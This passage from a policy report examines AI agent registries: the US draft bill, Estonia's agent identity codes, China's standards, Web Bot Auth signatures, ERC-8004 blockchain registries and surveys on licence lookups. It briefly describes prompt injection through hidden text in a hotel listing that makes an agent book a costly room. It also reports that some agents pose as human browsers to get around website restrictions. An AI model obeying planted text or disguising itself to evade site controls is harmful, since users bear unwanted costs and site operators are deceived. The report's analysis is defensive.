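The bill leaves open who pays when a properly registered and authorised agent does something its user did not want. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than expected. The firm finds nothing in the bill that divides such losses between consumers, sellers, platforms and providers, or that settles when an agent can bind its user to a contract. Existing rules on unauthorised payments help only partly, since they were not written for software that acts on its own.

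Fraudsters could exploit this through prompt injection, which means planting text that an agent mistakes for an instruction from its user. For example, hidden text in a hotel listing could make the travel start-up's agent book a $900 room. The start-up is registered, the user authorised the agent, and the platform checked both. The user can say she never asked for the room, the platform can say it followed the rules, and the start-up will blame the hotel, which may not exist. The user could use the registry to identify the company whose agent made the booking, and she could complain to the FTC, but the draft gives her no right to sue under the Act.

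The draft directs nine federal bodies, led by the FTC, to form a working group on harms that agents cause through "fraud, misuse, or genuine mistake". The group would propose ways to prevent harms to "businesses and the Government". The clause does not mention consumers. The FTC would have 180 days to set up the group, but the draft sets no deadline for the group's proposals.

Who bears the losses also affects how well the registry would work, because whoever has to pay for a fraud has a reason to prevent it. If platforms had to refund customers for frauds by agents they admitted, they would probably refuse unregistered providers routinely and look more closely at those that had only attested for themselves. The draft lets platforms check as little as they like, and existing law determines how much of the losses they bear.

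## State identity codes for agents in Estonia and China

The US bill would register the companies that offer AI agents. Estonia and China want to give identity codes to the agents, which could let someone trace a single agent to whoever is responsible for it. Estonia's code would identify the person an agent works for, while China's would mainly identify the company that supplies it.

### Estonia's plan from June to November

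Estonia already gives every resident a code like this, an 11-digit personal identification code that government databases, banks and doctors use to tell people apart. The number isn't secret, so knowing it doesn't prove who someone is. To log in to a bank or sign a contract, a person also needs a PIN and either an ID card or a phone-based equivalent (Mobile-ID or Smart-ID).

On 17 June 2026 the Estonian government announced that Prime Minister Kristen Michal had backed an advisory board's proposal to create identity codes for AI agents too. According to the announcement, *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (Government of Estonia, 2026), agents would act for people, companies or organisations within limits that others could verify and audit. For example, a user could let an agent view data but not change it, or spend only up to a fixed amount. Without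 such limits, someone who wants help with one tax return may have to give an AI assistant access to all their data and services.

Michal called the code "an AI personal identification code" in a post that appears in ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026). Bloomberg reported in its headline that bots would get legal rights. Luukas Ilves, the government's former chief information officer, writes in *Built for Delegation* (2026) that most of the coverage missed the point. In his personal view, the plan gives agents no new rights or legal personhood and only extends Estonia's existing systems for identity and delegation. A company director can already authorise an accountant to file the company's tax returns without handing over her ID card, and an agent might get its authority in a similar way.

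The draft law that followed in October was more modest. It would create an "agent code" linked to a person and kept in a shared register, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). The initial plan would have let individuals and companies register several agents. The draft would let only individuals register at first, with one agent each, and the government would see how that works before going further. Companies would therefore have to wait, although Liina Vahtras, the minister in charge, had presented registration in September as a way to close an "accountability gap" in business (*Before we power businesses with AI agents*, 2026).

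The government allowed only 12 days for consultation. The Russian-language business newspaper Деловые ведомости reported in *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026) that by 19 October practitioners, state bodies and lawyers had all criticised the draft, while other ministries had kept quiet. The State Chancellery, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, was the only government body to approve the draft by the deadline.

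The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November despite criticism. Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026) reports that supporters call the plan a bold step and critics call it a PR stunt. The Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, must approve the bill before it becomes law. Some details may have changed since the October draft.

### What the Estonian code would record and who could see it

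The register would record which person each code belongs to, so that authorities could check on whose behalf an agent is acting. Daily Baltic's account does not mention a public lookup. According to Teige (2026), in *Estonia's Code for AI*, the bill would amend the Public Information Act. This does not necessarily mean the public could search the register, because that Act also sets the general rules for state databases, including confidential ones. Teige writes that Estonia wants online services to recognise when AI is acting for a person, so a bank or shop might also be able to check the register, probably through software rather than a search page.

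There are good reasons to keep such a register closed. A public list of people who let software handle their affairs would reveal something about their private lives, and scammers could use it to choose targets.

The bill would let people register an agent, but there are no reports that it would require them to or make websites reject agents without a code. Suppose a woman in Tartu sends her agent to buy a plane ticket. If the agent presents its code, the airline can record that software bought the ticket for her. If the agent uses only her password and bank card, the airline will think she bought it herself. She has little reason to use the code unless services offer something in return, such as the limited powers that Michal promised in June.

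A missing code would therefore be weak evidence that an agent is illegitimate. If the woman uses one agent for travel and another for email, she can register only one, though the other is just as legitimate.

The entries should be fairly reliable. She would presumably log in with her ID card or Smart-ID to register, which would be much stronger evidence of her identity than the self-attestation the US draft allows. But the entry would show only that the agent is hers, not that she approved a particular purchase. Teige says it is harder to establish who authorised an action, and the spending limits in the June announcement would help more with that than the code alone.

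### Cybernetica's objections

The most detailed criticism came from Cybernetica, a technology company that helped design Estonia's digital state. It sent the government 11 pages of comments, calling the draft incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous, and advised ministries not to approve it as written.

Its development manager, Arne Ansper, argued that registering an agent does not make it secure. The agent would also need a strong way to prove its identity and to sign, comparable to an ID card, Mobile-ID or Smart-ID. He warned that overall security would fall if agents had weaker protection and their users gave them broad authority.

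Suppose the woman in Tartu lets her agent pay bills and sign contracts, and controls it through an app that needs only an email address and a password. A thief who guesses the password can pay and sign in her name without her ID card. Her agent's code would make this worse if banks and shops took it as a sign that the payments were genuine.

Cybernetica developed the technology behind Smart-ID and could benefit commercially from a rule that agents need something similar, but the objection is still a good one. The danger comes from combining weak protection with broad authority, so the government could reduce it by strengthening the protection or limiting the authority. The June announcement promised limits, but Daily Baltic's description of the October draft covers only the code, the person and the register.

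Vahtras replied that the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, not give AI agents identities of their own. This answers those who feared that Estonia was creating software citizens, but it only partly answers Ansper. If the code is only a label and carries no authority, a thief who steals it gains little. But such a label also does not give an agent limited powers, so people will keep handing over their passwords and card numbers, even though Vahtras herself cites the practice of giving agents credit card details as a reason for the state to step in.

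A label could still be useful in a dispute. If a customer denies making a payment, the label could help her bank determine whether the order came from her or from her agent. This works only when the agent uses its code, though, and a thief with the customer's own login would have no reason to use one.

### China's standard for connecting agents

China's identity codes began as part of a plan to make agents from different companies work together. On 26 June 2026 the State Administration for Market Regulation, which oversees national standards, released a standard called "Artificial Intelligence Agent Interconnection". Its seven parts include the overall architecture, identity codes and how agents use tools, according to *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026), which draws on a report by the state broadcaster CCTV.

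If a phone's assistant asks a restaurant's booking agent for a table, each program needs a way to recognise the other. The standard aims to provide a single identity management system for all AI agents. CCTV also emphasised that companies could plug in standard components, which would make agents cheaper to develop and quicker to launch. Such a system is close to what programmers mean by a registry, a directory that helps software find other software, although a common identity code could also help with tracing.

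The standard is probably not binding by itself. China has mandatory and recommended national standards, and those for connecting products are usually recommended. Cao also calls this one a "guideline". If so, a company could ignore it until a law, a contract or a regulator's notice required it to comply.

### The notice on phones and other devices

In November a regulator's notice did refer to the standard. On 6 November the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued rules for phones, tablets and wearable devices that come with AI agents already installed, according to Winzheng's *MIIT Notice No. 42* (2026), an article on an AI news site. Manufacturers already need a network access licence from the ministry before they can sell a phone in China. Until now the tests for this licence covered hardware, such as radio signals. Under the notice, a device must also pass tests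 of its agent:

- The agent has to work properly with the device, including in how it uses permissions and protects data.
- The manufacturer has to complete an assessment of the risk of fraud.
- The manufacturer also has to complete an evaluation of the device's ability to prevent fraud.

These tests appear to be binding, because a manufacturer that fails them can't get the licence. This makes the notice a form of licensing in Friedman's sense. After the sale, a manufacturer must also give the ministry a plan before it sends out an upgrade, covering the timing, the users affected and the measures against fraud, and wait for experts to evaluate it. This deals with the problem of approvals that no longer match the software, but it could delay an urgent security fix unless the ministry makes exceptions.

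It is less clear whether the identity code is compulsory. Winzheng's headline says every device must carry one, while the article says agents "should" have a code with reference to the national standards. Translators often use "should" for a Chinese word that means "shall" in regulations, so the code may well be compulsory. Winzheng also describes the standards as still under development, whereas Cao reported their release in June. Some parts of the series may be unfinished, in which case manufacturers may not yet know exactly what code to install.

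Winzheng compares the code to an IMEI, a phone's unique serial number, and says regulators could use it to trace a problem to a particular version of an agent and its vendor. That would help if thousands of phones began sending money to the wrong accounts after an upgrade. It would be less useful for finding a person who used a properly working agent to cheat somebody, because the police would need to connect the agent to a phone number, which people in China already have to register under their real names.

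The notice also lets app developers decide whether agents may operate their apps, and app stores may install agents only within the limits developers set. A bank could bar all agents from its app, so that a scammer who hijacked a customer's agent couldn't use it to make payments there. A large shopping app could also exclude a rival's agent. The US bill would instead require large platforms to admit agents from registered providers.

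### How the two schemes differ

| | Estonia | China |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To distinguish a person's actions from their agent's and link the agent to that person | To connect agents securely and, on devices, to reduce fraud and other risks |
| Coverage | One agent per individual at first | All AI agents under the standard; agents on phones, tablets and wearables under the notice |
| Who checks | Authorities, and perhaps online services | MIIT, before a device goes on sale and before upgrades |
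| What happens to an unregistered agent | Probably nothing | The device may not get a licence if the code is compulsory; the notice does not affect agents running elsewhere |

Estonia's register would be more useful for identifying whose agent placed an order. China's notice puts more pressure on companies, because a manufacturer that ignores it loses access to a huge market. But the ministry's tests take place before a phone goes on sale or gets an upgrade, so they don't check each message or payment.

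### A foreign scammer who never registers

Suppose the scammer who wrote to the bank's customer lives abroad, runs his agent on a rented server and never registers it.

If the customer is Estonian, the register would almost certainly not stop a scammer posing as her bank. Only individuals can register agents at first, so the bank would have no entry to compare his message with. She probably could not search the register anyway. The lack of an agent code would not show that the message was fraudulent, because most honest messages would lack one too.

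An Estonian bank already stops the scammer from logging in as the customer without her ID card or Smart-ID. His scam works by persuading her to log in and move the money herself. The new codes might give him another pretext, because he could write that her agent code was about to expire and ask her to confirm it with Smart-ID. If she did, he might be able to register an agent of his own in her name.

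The case is also realistic for China, where gangs working from Myanmar and Cambodia have defrauded many people. The device notice would not apply to the scammer's server, since he isn't selling phones in China. He would not need an approved agent on his phone either, because he could send messages through any service that accepted him. The interconnection standard could hinder him if Chinese messaging and payment companies refused to deal with agents that had no valid code, but he could still make his agent pass as a human user.

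Both governments could do more by protecting the customer's own agent. If she lets it read her messages and pay her bills, the scammer may try to trick the agent instead of her. A €100 spending limit, of the kind Estonia described in June, would cap what he could take this way. China's fraud-prevention evaluation could also help if it tests whether an agent refuses a suspicious payment or warns its owner. These protections would work even though the scammer never registered.

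## Agent identities that software checks automatically

Under the US bill, platforms would automatically check whether an agent's provider had registered, so customers would not have to look it up. Some websites already check agents automatically through a scheme called Web Bot Auth, though no law requires it. The scheme lets a site confirm the internet address whose owner vouches for an agent before deciding whether to let the agent in.

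### How a website checks an agent

Suppose a travel company's agent visits a hotel's website to book a room. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the technical rules for a four-step check of the agent's identity.

1. The travel company creates a pair of linked keys, which are long numbers. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a file at a standard address on its own domain. Only someone with the private key can produce a signature that matches the public key.
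2. The agent signs its request to the hotel's site. It attaches the signature, the address of the key file, and a note of what the signature covers and when it expires. The signature must cover at least the name of the hotel's site and the address of the key file, so nobody can reuse it on a different site.
3. The hotel's site fetches the key file over an encrypted connection and checks the signature. It keeps a copy of the file so that it doesn't have to fetch it for every request.
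4. The site looks for the travel company's address on a list of agents it accepts, and then admits, slows down or blocks the agent.

The hotel doesn't need an earlier agreement with the travel company. If the key file is offline and the site has no copy, the request counts as unverified. Meunier and Major advise sites not to treat such a request as either genuine or fake.

The scheme leaves the fourth step to each site, and many sites will leave it to an intermediary. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, keeps a list of "signed agents". According to Lee's *The age of agents*, an operator applies through an online form, Cloudflare validates the agent's signatures, and the agent must comply with Cloudflare's policy. The first outside entries, in 2025, were OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, and the remote browsing services Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Anyone can read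 the list online, so it is already a public registry of agents, though a private company runs it. Cloudflare also lists its own remote browsing product, so it decides whether to list its competitors.

### Adoption and formal status

Adoption of Web Bot Auth is growing but patchy. According to the *Web Bot Auth directory* from Lumar, which sells website-testing software, in August 2026 OpenAI was signing requests, Amazon's agent-hosting service AgentCore signed them by default, and Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai could verify signatures. Lumar still considered the scheme "niche on the open web".

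In May 2026, Google published instructions for websites on checking signatures from its agents, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Web Bot Auth* (2026). Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* explains that only some requests from Google's agents are signed, so a site that rejected every unsigned request would turn away some genuine ones. Search Engine Journal quotes Google's advice to keep relying on older signals, such as the network address a request comes from.

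Web Bot Auth is not yet a standard. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is still developing it, and the September 2026 draft expires in March 2027. Many other proposals for agent identity have even less standing because they are individual drafts, which anyone may submit to the IETF. According to the notice on an earlier text by Meunier and Major, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture*, the IETF does not endorse individual drafts and they have no formal standing. A proposed format for lists of signing agents, which Meunier wrote with two colleagues, is also an individual draft.

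### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a key from the travel company's file signed the parts of the request that the signature covers. Meunier and Major say it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request.

A fraudster can therefore buy a domain, publish a key and sign perfectly valid requests. An incompetent agent can sign a booking for the wrong week. The scheme also doesn't check that the user consented, because it does not authenticate human users or define how they delegate authority. A booking that results from prompt injection will carry a valid signature, just as one the user wanted would.

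A signature doesn't prove that AI is involved. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can use an agent's authenticated identity, just as a program can use a person's password.

Some signatures also identify the company that supplies the browser rather than the person using it. Browserbase and Anchor Browser rent out browsers that run on remote computers, and under Cloudflare's scheme the rental platform signs the requests. A fraudster who rents a browser might therefore send requests signed by a respectable company. Investigators could trace the signature to the rental company, which might know who paid, but a hotel receiving the requests would learn only that somebody had rented a browser.

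The scheme is better at showing a site that it is dealing with the same party as last time. If the travel company's agent floods the hotel with false bookings, the hotel can block the company's address, and the agent can't avoid the block by changing its name or network. The company could still get around the block by setting up a new address, which Meunier and Major don't try to prevent. They designed the scheme for honest operators who want sites to recognise them.

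### Stolen keys and look-alike names

A thief who copies the travel company's private key can sign as its agent. The scheme has no way to revoke a key immediately. The company can delete the public key from its file, but each site will keep accepting the key until that site's copy of the file expires. In the draft's example a copy lasts a day, so the thief could keep committing fraud as the agent for up to a day after the company deletes the key.

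Someone who sees a signed request may be able to impersonate the agent without its key. If the signature covers only the name of the hotel's site and the address of the key file, as the rules allow, it can be reused for any page and any content on that site until it expires. Encryption normally hides requests from outsiders, but a careless intermediary could leak one. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours and encourage signers to cover more of the request. For a payment, the signature should also cover the amount and the recipient. Those details are often in the body of the request, which the scheme doesn't require a signature to cover.

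Software should be better than people at spotting look-alike names. A customer may not notice that "yourbank-agents.com" isn't her bank's domain, but a program that compares it with a list of exact addresses will detect the mismatch. The check fails if the site accepts any valid signature, or if the person who maintains the list approves the look-alike. An encrypted connection confirms which domain served the key file, but not that the domain belongs to the company its name suggests.

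A site can also make the technical mistake of storing the keys it has seen without recording where each one came from. A fraudster could then sign with his own key but give the bank's address, and the site would attribute the request to the bank. The bank couldn't detect or stop this, because the site would never fetch the bank's key file.

### How many agents identify themselves

The simplest way to avoid the check is to send requests without a signature. Meunier and Major stress that an unsigned request reveals nothing about its sender, because most requests, including those from ordinary people's browsers, carry no signature.

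*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a review of public information on 30 prominent agents, found that few could reliably identify themselves to websites:

| What the public information showed | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Signs its requests cryptographically (ChatGPT Agent) | 1 |
| Publishes a stable name and network addresses that sites can check | 7 |
| Presents itself as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection | 6 |
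| Documents no practice of disclosing by default that it is an AI | 21 |

These figures count products rather than visits, so a popular agent that signs could account for a large share of traffic. They also predate Google and Amazon starting to sign. But some developers have a commercial reason to avoid identification. According to the index, Browser Use, an open-source agent, advertises that it gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human".

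The US bill does not cover agents that work through a person's own browser, and signatures often don't either. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) tested seven browsing agents, five of which ran on the user's own computer. They report that OpenAI's Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern do not use Web Bot Auth.

Wang and colleagues built a test website, switched on Cloudflare's free tools for blocking AI bots, and asked seven AI agents to book a flight, shop and post in a forum. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, and the other six completed the tasks. Manus was on Cloudflare's list of verified bots, so the tools probably recognised it because it had identified itself. Cloudflare's paid products may do better, but a developer who saw this result would have less reason to make an agent identify itself.

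Websites can instead study how a visitor behaves. The agents in this test jumped straight to whatever they clicked on, whereas people moved the mouse across the page. Using such clues and technical details of the browser, Wang and colleagues' own software distinguished the seven agents from one another and from 56 students almost perfectly. It was somewhat less accurate on a task it had not seen in training, and much less accurate when it used only behaviour. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) identified six agents with 100 percent accuracy on a single test site. But neither set of agents was trying hard to hide, and a fraudster's agent could imitate human mouse movements. Recognising the software also doesn't identify the person using it, since a fraudster and an honest shopper can both run Comet.

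There appears to be no published estimate of how many visits under a well-known agent's name come from someone else. Without signatures, faking a name is easy because a program can put any name in its request. The documented disputes mostly concern agents that pass as people. Kang and colleagues cite Cloudflare's finding that Perplexity got around websites' restrictions by posing as ordinary users, and the index reports that Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. Checking signatures would not expose either practice, because the site sees what looks like an ordinary unsigned visitor.

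### Lists based on domain names

A signature is only as useful as the list the site consults afterwards. Some proposed lists build on internet domain names or copy how companies administer them. Domain names help against impersonation because banks and shops already have well-known domains, and a fraudster can't publish a key on a bank's domain without breaking into it.

The Agent Name Service is a proposed directory for finding agents. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, describe it as part of a larger identity framework that relies on outside issuers to vouch for what an agent can do. They object that someone who compromised an issuer could get approval for an agent whose model had been secretly swapped. They are promoting a rival framework, but the objection applies to any list whose entries depend on a third party's assurances.

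*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a more elaborate design, with a central authority that sets policy, operators that keep the databases and competing registrars that enrol agents. The highest levels of trust would require a security chip or similar hardware with a key that can't be copied, so a fraudster who wanted a hundred such identities would need a hundred devices. This could stop someone from flooding a market with fake agents, but a fraudster impersonating a bank would need only one device. Agents without the hardware could also register, at a lower level of trust.

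Drake's registry would not necessarily help anyone find out who is responsible for an agent, because it allows for human operators but does not require them. Identities are permanent once issued. Drake compares the registry to "a birth certificate office, not a police department" and leaves judgements about conduct to others. The proposal is an individual draft, not an adopted standard, and its stated expiry date was 31 October 2026.

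There is little evidence on how well lists like these keep out dead or fake entries, because most of them are still proposals.

### Open lists on blockchains

There is far more evidence on ERC-8004, a design for agent registries on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers that no single organisation controls. *AgentValve* (2026) describes it as a proposed standard, but ERC-8004 registries have been live since January 2026. Anyone can register an agent by paying a small transaction fee. Each entry is a token that its owner can transfer and that can link to a file describing the agent. A second registry stores reviews. A third, for independent checks of agents' work, had not launched on the main networks by May.

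The number of entries has grown quickly. An updated version of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) counts 530,266 registrations from 321,100 addresses by 1 September 2026. On some networks, many addresses had registered about one agent each. According to the paper, this is consistent with people creating addresses to collect the free tokens that blockchain projects sometimes give to early users.

Most entries don't lead to a working agent. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined all 173,473 registrations on three networks up to 13 May. They looked for entries with a valid file that declared at least one service, such as a web address where the agent could be reached:

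| Network | Registered agents | No link to a description file | Valid file with a declared service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 53% | 3% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 9% | 4% |
| Base | 50,985 | 37% | 15% |

Across the three networks, about 7 percent of entries passed. The share of working agents may be lower, since an agent can declare a service that doesn't work.

Many entries were near-copies of one another. Of the 98,702 agents with a usable description, the 50 most common descriptions covered 77 percent. Duplicates aren't always fraudulent, because some platforms register agents in bulk and hand them to their users. But someone searching such a list for her bank's agent would have to sort through many near-identical entries, and nothing stops a stranger from registering an agent under the bank's name.

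The reviews are meant to help users choose between agents, but they are very cheap to manipulate. The only firm rule bars an agent's owner or authorised operator from reviewing it, and an owner can get round this by opening another account. At least 98.7 percent of reviews on each network included no evidence of a payment or a completed task.

The registry can return the plain average of an agent's scores, and it sets almost no limit on how high or low a score can be. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9. Xiong and colleagues calculate that a single score of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero.

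A cap of 100 on scores would help only a little. If an agent has n reviews with an average of m, and its owner wants to raise the average to t, the number of perfect scores needed is

n × (t − m) / (100 − t), rounded up.

An agent with ten reviews averaging 85 would need five perfect scores to reach 90. In the data, the median agent needed just one. Posting a review cost a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two networks.

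Some agents' reputations seem to be manufactured. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts got their first money from a common source. These made up 74 percent of reviewers on Ethereum, 59 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 91 percent on Base. A shared source doesn't prove that reviews are fake, since one company could fund several honest accounts. But in the largest groups, reviewers also moved from agent to agent, repeating the same scores and labels. Without the flagged reviewers, 87 percent of the rated agents on Base would have no rating.

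ERC-8004's designers warn against using an unfiltered average and expect others to build services that select trustworthy reviewers. Those services barely exist yet. The sums at stake have been small, with a median of 70 cents in payments per agent on Base. The danger would grow if people let their agents choose sellers by score, because, as *AgentValve* notes, nothing in the reputation system limits how much an agent might pay a fraudulent seller.

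Domain-based lists look like a better basis for stopping impersonation than open blockchain lists. A domain can connect an agent to an organisation that people already know, though it can't show that its owner is honest. An open blockchain list creates a new name without that connection, and its reviews are a poor substitute for it.

### Software that checks for the user

A public registry could help even if few people searched it, because a person's phone, browser or email program could check every agent that contacted them. Browsers already check websites' certificates automatically. In the earlier invented example, perfect checking would raise the share of frauds stopped from 41 to 51 percent. The gain would be much larger if only 5 percent of people would otherwise have checked.

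Web Bot Auth would not be enough, however, because it covers requests that agents send to websites, and the bank customer received a message. Her phone would need a way to check signatures on messages and a reliable list of the addresses that belong to her bank. Drake has drafted a companion specification for email, and phone networks have their own checks on callers and text senders. The software would also have to block the message or show her a warning that she wouldn't dismiss.

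The hardest problem is still the scammer who leaves out the signature and pretends to be a human employee. To catch him, the phone would need a record that the customer's bank signs everything it sends, whether a person or an agent wrote it, and would have to treat any unsigned message in the bank's name as suspect. That could work well and would also stop human scammers, but the record would be a register of the bank's official channels rather than of its AI agents.

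Automatic checks would leave out people with old phones or landlines, and people whose messaging apps don't support them. Customers of a small bank that hadn't enrolled would get no warning either. Some of these people are probably among those most likely to be defrauded, and the checks could leave them worse off if fraudsters concentrated on them.

Signatures should be cheap for small developers. A developer needs a domain, a key file and some free software, and Meunier and Major argue that this is much easier than buying a dedicated block of network addresses, one of the older ways to be recognisable. Getting on to the lists would be harder. If every large intermediary had its own form and policy, a two-person company might spend weeks on applications that a large company could give to its compliance department. And if a small developer's key file went offline, sites that blocked everything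 they couldn't verify could shut out its agent once their copies of the file expired.

The developer of an open-source agent that people run on their own computers can't include one private key with the program, because anyone who downloaded it could extract the key and sign requests as any other user. Each user would need their own key or would have to send requests through a company that signs for them.

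Personal keys would make fraud easier to trace, but would also let websites track a person from one site to another. Meunier and Major therefore recommend keys that represent a company or a role rather than an individual. The checks can also leak information. If the customer's phone checked every message against a central registry, the registry's operator would learn which banks, clinics and shops contact her. Her phone could avoid this by periodically downloading the whole list, if the list was public and not too large. Reports of stolen keys would then reach her phone a little later.

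Detecting agents by watching how visitors type and move the mouse is probably worse for privacy than checking signatures, because a site has to watch everyone to find the agents. Kang and colleagues cite a study of more than 150,000 people in which browsing behaviour removed 78 to 85 percent of a user's anonymity within the first minute of a session. A signature from a company's agent reveals very little by comparison about the person it works for.

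## How often people look up licensed professionals

A public lookup protects only the people who use it, unless software or an intermediary checks for them. No good figures exist yet on how often people look up AI agents. But Americans have long been able to look up their brokers, doctors and builders online, and surveys show roughly how many do.

People probably look up licensed professionals more often than they would look up AI agents, because looking up a professional is easier. Someone choosing a financial adviser knows the adviser's name and can take a week to decide, whereas the bank's customer has been told in a message to move her savings immediately.

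### Brokers and financial advisers

The longest series of figures comes from the educational foundation of FINRA, the private body that Congress authorised to oversee US brokers. FINRA runs BrokerCheck, a free website where anyone can look up a broker's past jobs, qualifications and disciplinary record. Every three years the foundation asks people who have investments outside retirement accounts whether they have checked a financial professional's background, registration or licence with a state or federal regulator. *Investors in the United States* (Lin, Bumcrot and colleagues, 2025) reports that 24 percent had done so in 2015, 23 percent in 2018, 18 percent in 2021 and 20 percent in 2024. The 2024 survey covered 2,861 investors.

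These figures overstate how often people check before a particular decision. An investor who looked up one broker years ago counts the same as one who looks up every broker. If each investor had dealt with five professionals and had a 4.4 percent chance of checking each one, 20 percent of investors would have checked at least once. The result would also be 20 percent if a fifth of investors checked every time and the rest never did. The answers are also self-reported, and people may like to say they have been careful.

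Some investors have never used a professional and so had nobody to check, but excluding them seems to make little difference to the rate. FINRA's *A New Investor Study* (2016) puts the 2015 rate of checking at 23 percent among investors who had used one. By comparison, 69 percent of investors had read an online restaurant review, and 38 percent of used-car buyers had used Carfax, a service that reports a vehicle's history. Buying a used car is a somewhat fairer comparison, since people choose restaurants far more often than brokers. Most used-car buyers had not used Carfax.

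A larger survey from 2009 found an even lower rate. *Financial adviser background checks* (Balasubramnian, Brisker and Gradisher, 2014) analysed the answers of 15,188 people who had recently used a financial adviser, including advisers on debt, mortgages, insurance and tax. Only 14.2 percent had checked an adviser's background, though 45.9 percent usually put some effort into the choice by considering more than one adviser. The records were also scattered, so a thorough check could involve FINRA, the Securities and Exchange Commission (the federal investment regulator) and the regulators of 50 states.

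People are more likely to look up a professional when they rely on a particular person. In the 2024 survey, 45 percent of those who often traded through a financial professional had looked one up, compared with 25 percent of those who often traded on a website or app. These groups overlap because many investors trade both ways. Both figures are above the overall 20 percent because they exclude people who rarely trade. A customer who deals with her bank mainly through an app or an AI agent may be more like the online traders, who have no particular person to look up.

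People also need a reason to be suspicious, and many investors don't recognise one. When Lin and colleagues asked people whether they would invest in something with a guaranteed, risk-free return of 25 percent a year, half said yes, 30 percent were unsure and 21 percent said no.

### A licence badge beside the price

Perhaps people would use information about licences if they didn't have to go looking for it. Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2020), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, tested this on a large US platform for home services such as painting and plumbing. A customer describes the job, and several professionals send quotes. Each quote shows the price, the professional's average rating and number of reviews, and sometimes a badge confirming their licence.

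Farronato and colleagues compared quotes from the same professional shortly before and shortly after the badge appeared, since professionals with the badge may differ in many other ways from those without it. The platform displayed the badge only after verifying the proof of a licence that the professional had uploaded, which took a median of six days. According to the platform's staff, the length of the delay had nothing to do with the professional. The professional had the licence throughout, so only what customers could see had changed.

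The badge made no statistically significant difference to whether customers hired the professional. The data covered about 1.9 million quotes from 2015, but the margin of error still allows for an increase of about one percentage point. That would matter somewhat, because only 7 percent of quotes led to a recorded hire.

The same method did detect an effect of reviews. A professional's chance of being hired rose by 2.8 percentage points after a first review, which was usually five stars. Customers also responded strongly to price. In a separate analysis that accounted for price and reputation, the badge was worth about as much as cutting a $200 quote to $197, or adding 0.06 of a star to the average rating, under the estimate most favourable to licensing.

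The badge may have done so little for several reasons. Customers may have assumed that everyone on the platform had a licence. Some professionals mentioned their licence in their profile, so careful readers may have learned nothing new from the badge. Customers may also have relied on reviews to judge quality. In the 2024 published version of their study, Farronato and colleagues report some evidence that people treat licences and reviews as substitutes. If people judge AI agents in the same way, reviews, including fake ones, could reduce the weight they give to a registry entry.

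The badge mattered more when a customer received quotes from professionals with and without it. A platform that lists several shopping agents side by side could create that contrast, but the bank's customer has only one message and nothing to compare it with.

The researchers also surveyed over 5,200 people across the United States who had paid for home improvements in the past year. Asked for up to three reasons for choosing their provider, half mentioned price, and fewer than 40 people, under 1 percent, mentioned licensing. About 61 percent did know that their provider had a licence, but most of them learned it late or from the provider. Farronato and colleagues give the breakdown in an online appendix:

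| How the customer knew the provider had a licence | Share of all customers |
|---|---|
| It was in the contract they signed | 32% |
| The provider told them | 20% |
| They saw it on Yelp or a similar website | 5% |
| They verified it on a government website | 4% |

The 4 percent may be the most useful lookup rate available, because it concerns one particular hire rather than all the hires a person has ever made. It may be slightly low, because people seem to have given only one answer each, so someone who read the contract and then checked the official site might be counted in the first row. The question also went only to people who said the provider had a licence, which leaves out anyone who searched and found nothing.

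Another 37 percent of customers didn't know whether the job legally required a licence, so if they had searched and found no entry, they would not have known whether to worry.

Looking up a licence can also be difficult. Farronato and colleagues struggled to verify some professionals' licences on state licensing boards' websites. They suggest that a professional may have registered under a different name, let the licence expire or held another type of licence. A registry of agents could easily have the same problem if a company sold an agent under a brand name but registered it under the company's legal name.

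### Lawyers and doctors

The highest figure comes from a British survey of 2,009 people, conducted in March 2024 for the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales. SRA's *Consumer polling* reports that 47 percent of those who had used a solicitor in the past two years said they had checked whether the provider was regulated.

This is more than twice the US rate for financial professionals, but it is based on only about 540 people who had used a solicitor. All the respondents belonged to an online survey panel, so they were probably more comfortable than average with looking things up. Some may also have said they had checked when they had only glanced at a notice on the firm's own website, which a fraudster can copy. Still, the figure is some evidence that checking could become fairly common for an expensive service that people buy rarely and have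 time to choose.

For doctors, the best figures measure whether people know how to check. A 2018 survey for the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) found that 27 percent of US adults knew how to find out whether a doctor had ever faced disciplinary action, according to HealthDay's *Survey indicates physician misconduct is underreported* (2019). The FSMB runs a free national search tool, DocInfo. Younger adults were less likely to know how to check, and 51 percent of all adults didn't know that state medical boards license doctors. Since people can't search a register they don't know how to find, 27 percent is a rough upper limit on the share who would do so without help.

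Those who do search may not find much. Texas Watch's *Leading Patient Advocates Find Safety Information Lacking* summarises a 2021 review of 64 state medical board websites. Most boards provided less than half of the information the reviewers thought patients needed.

### Why people value licences they don't check

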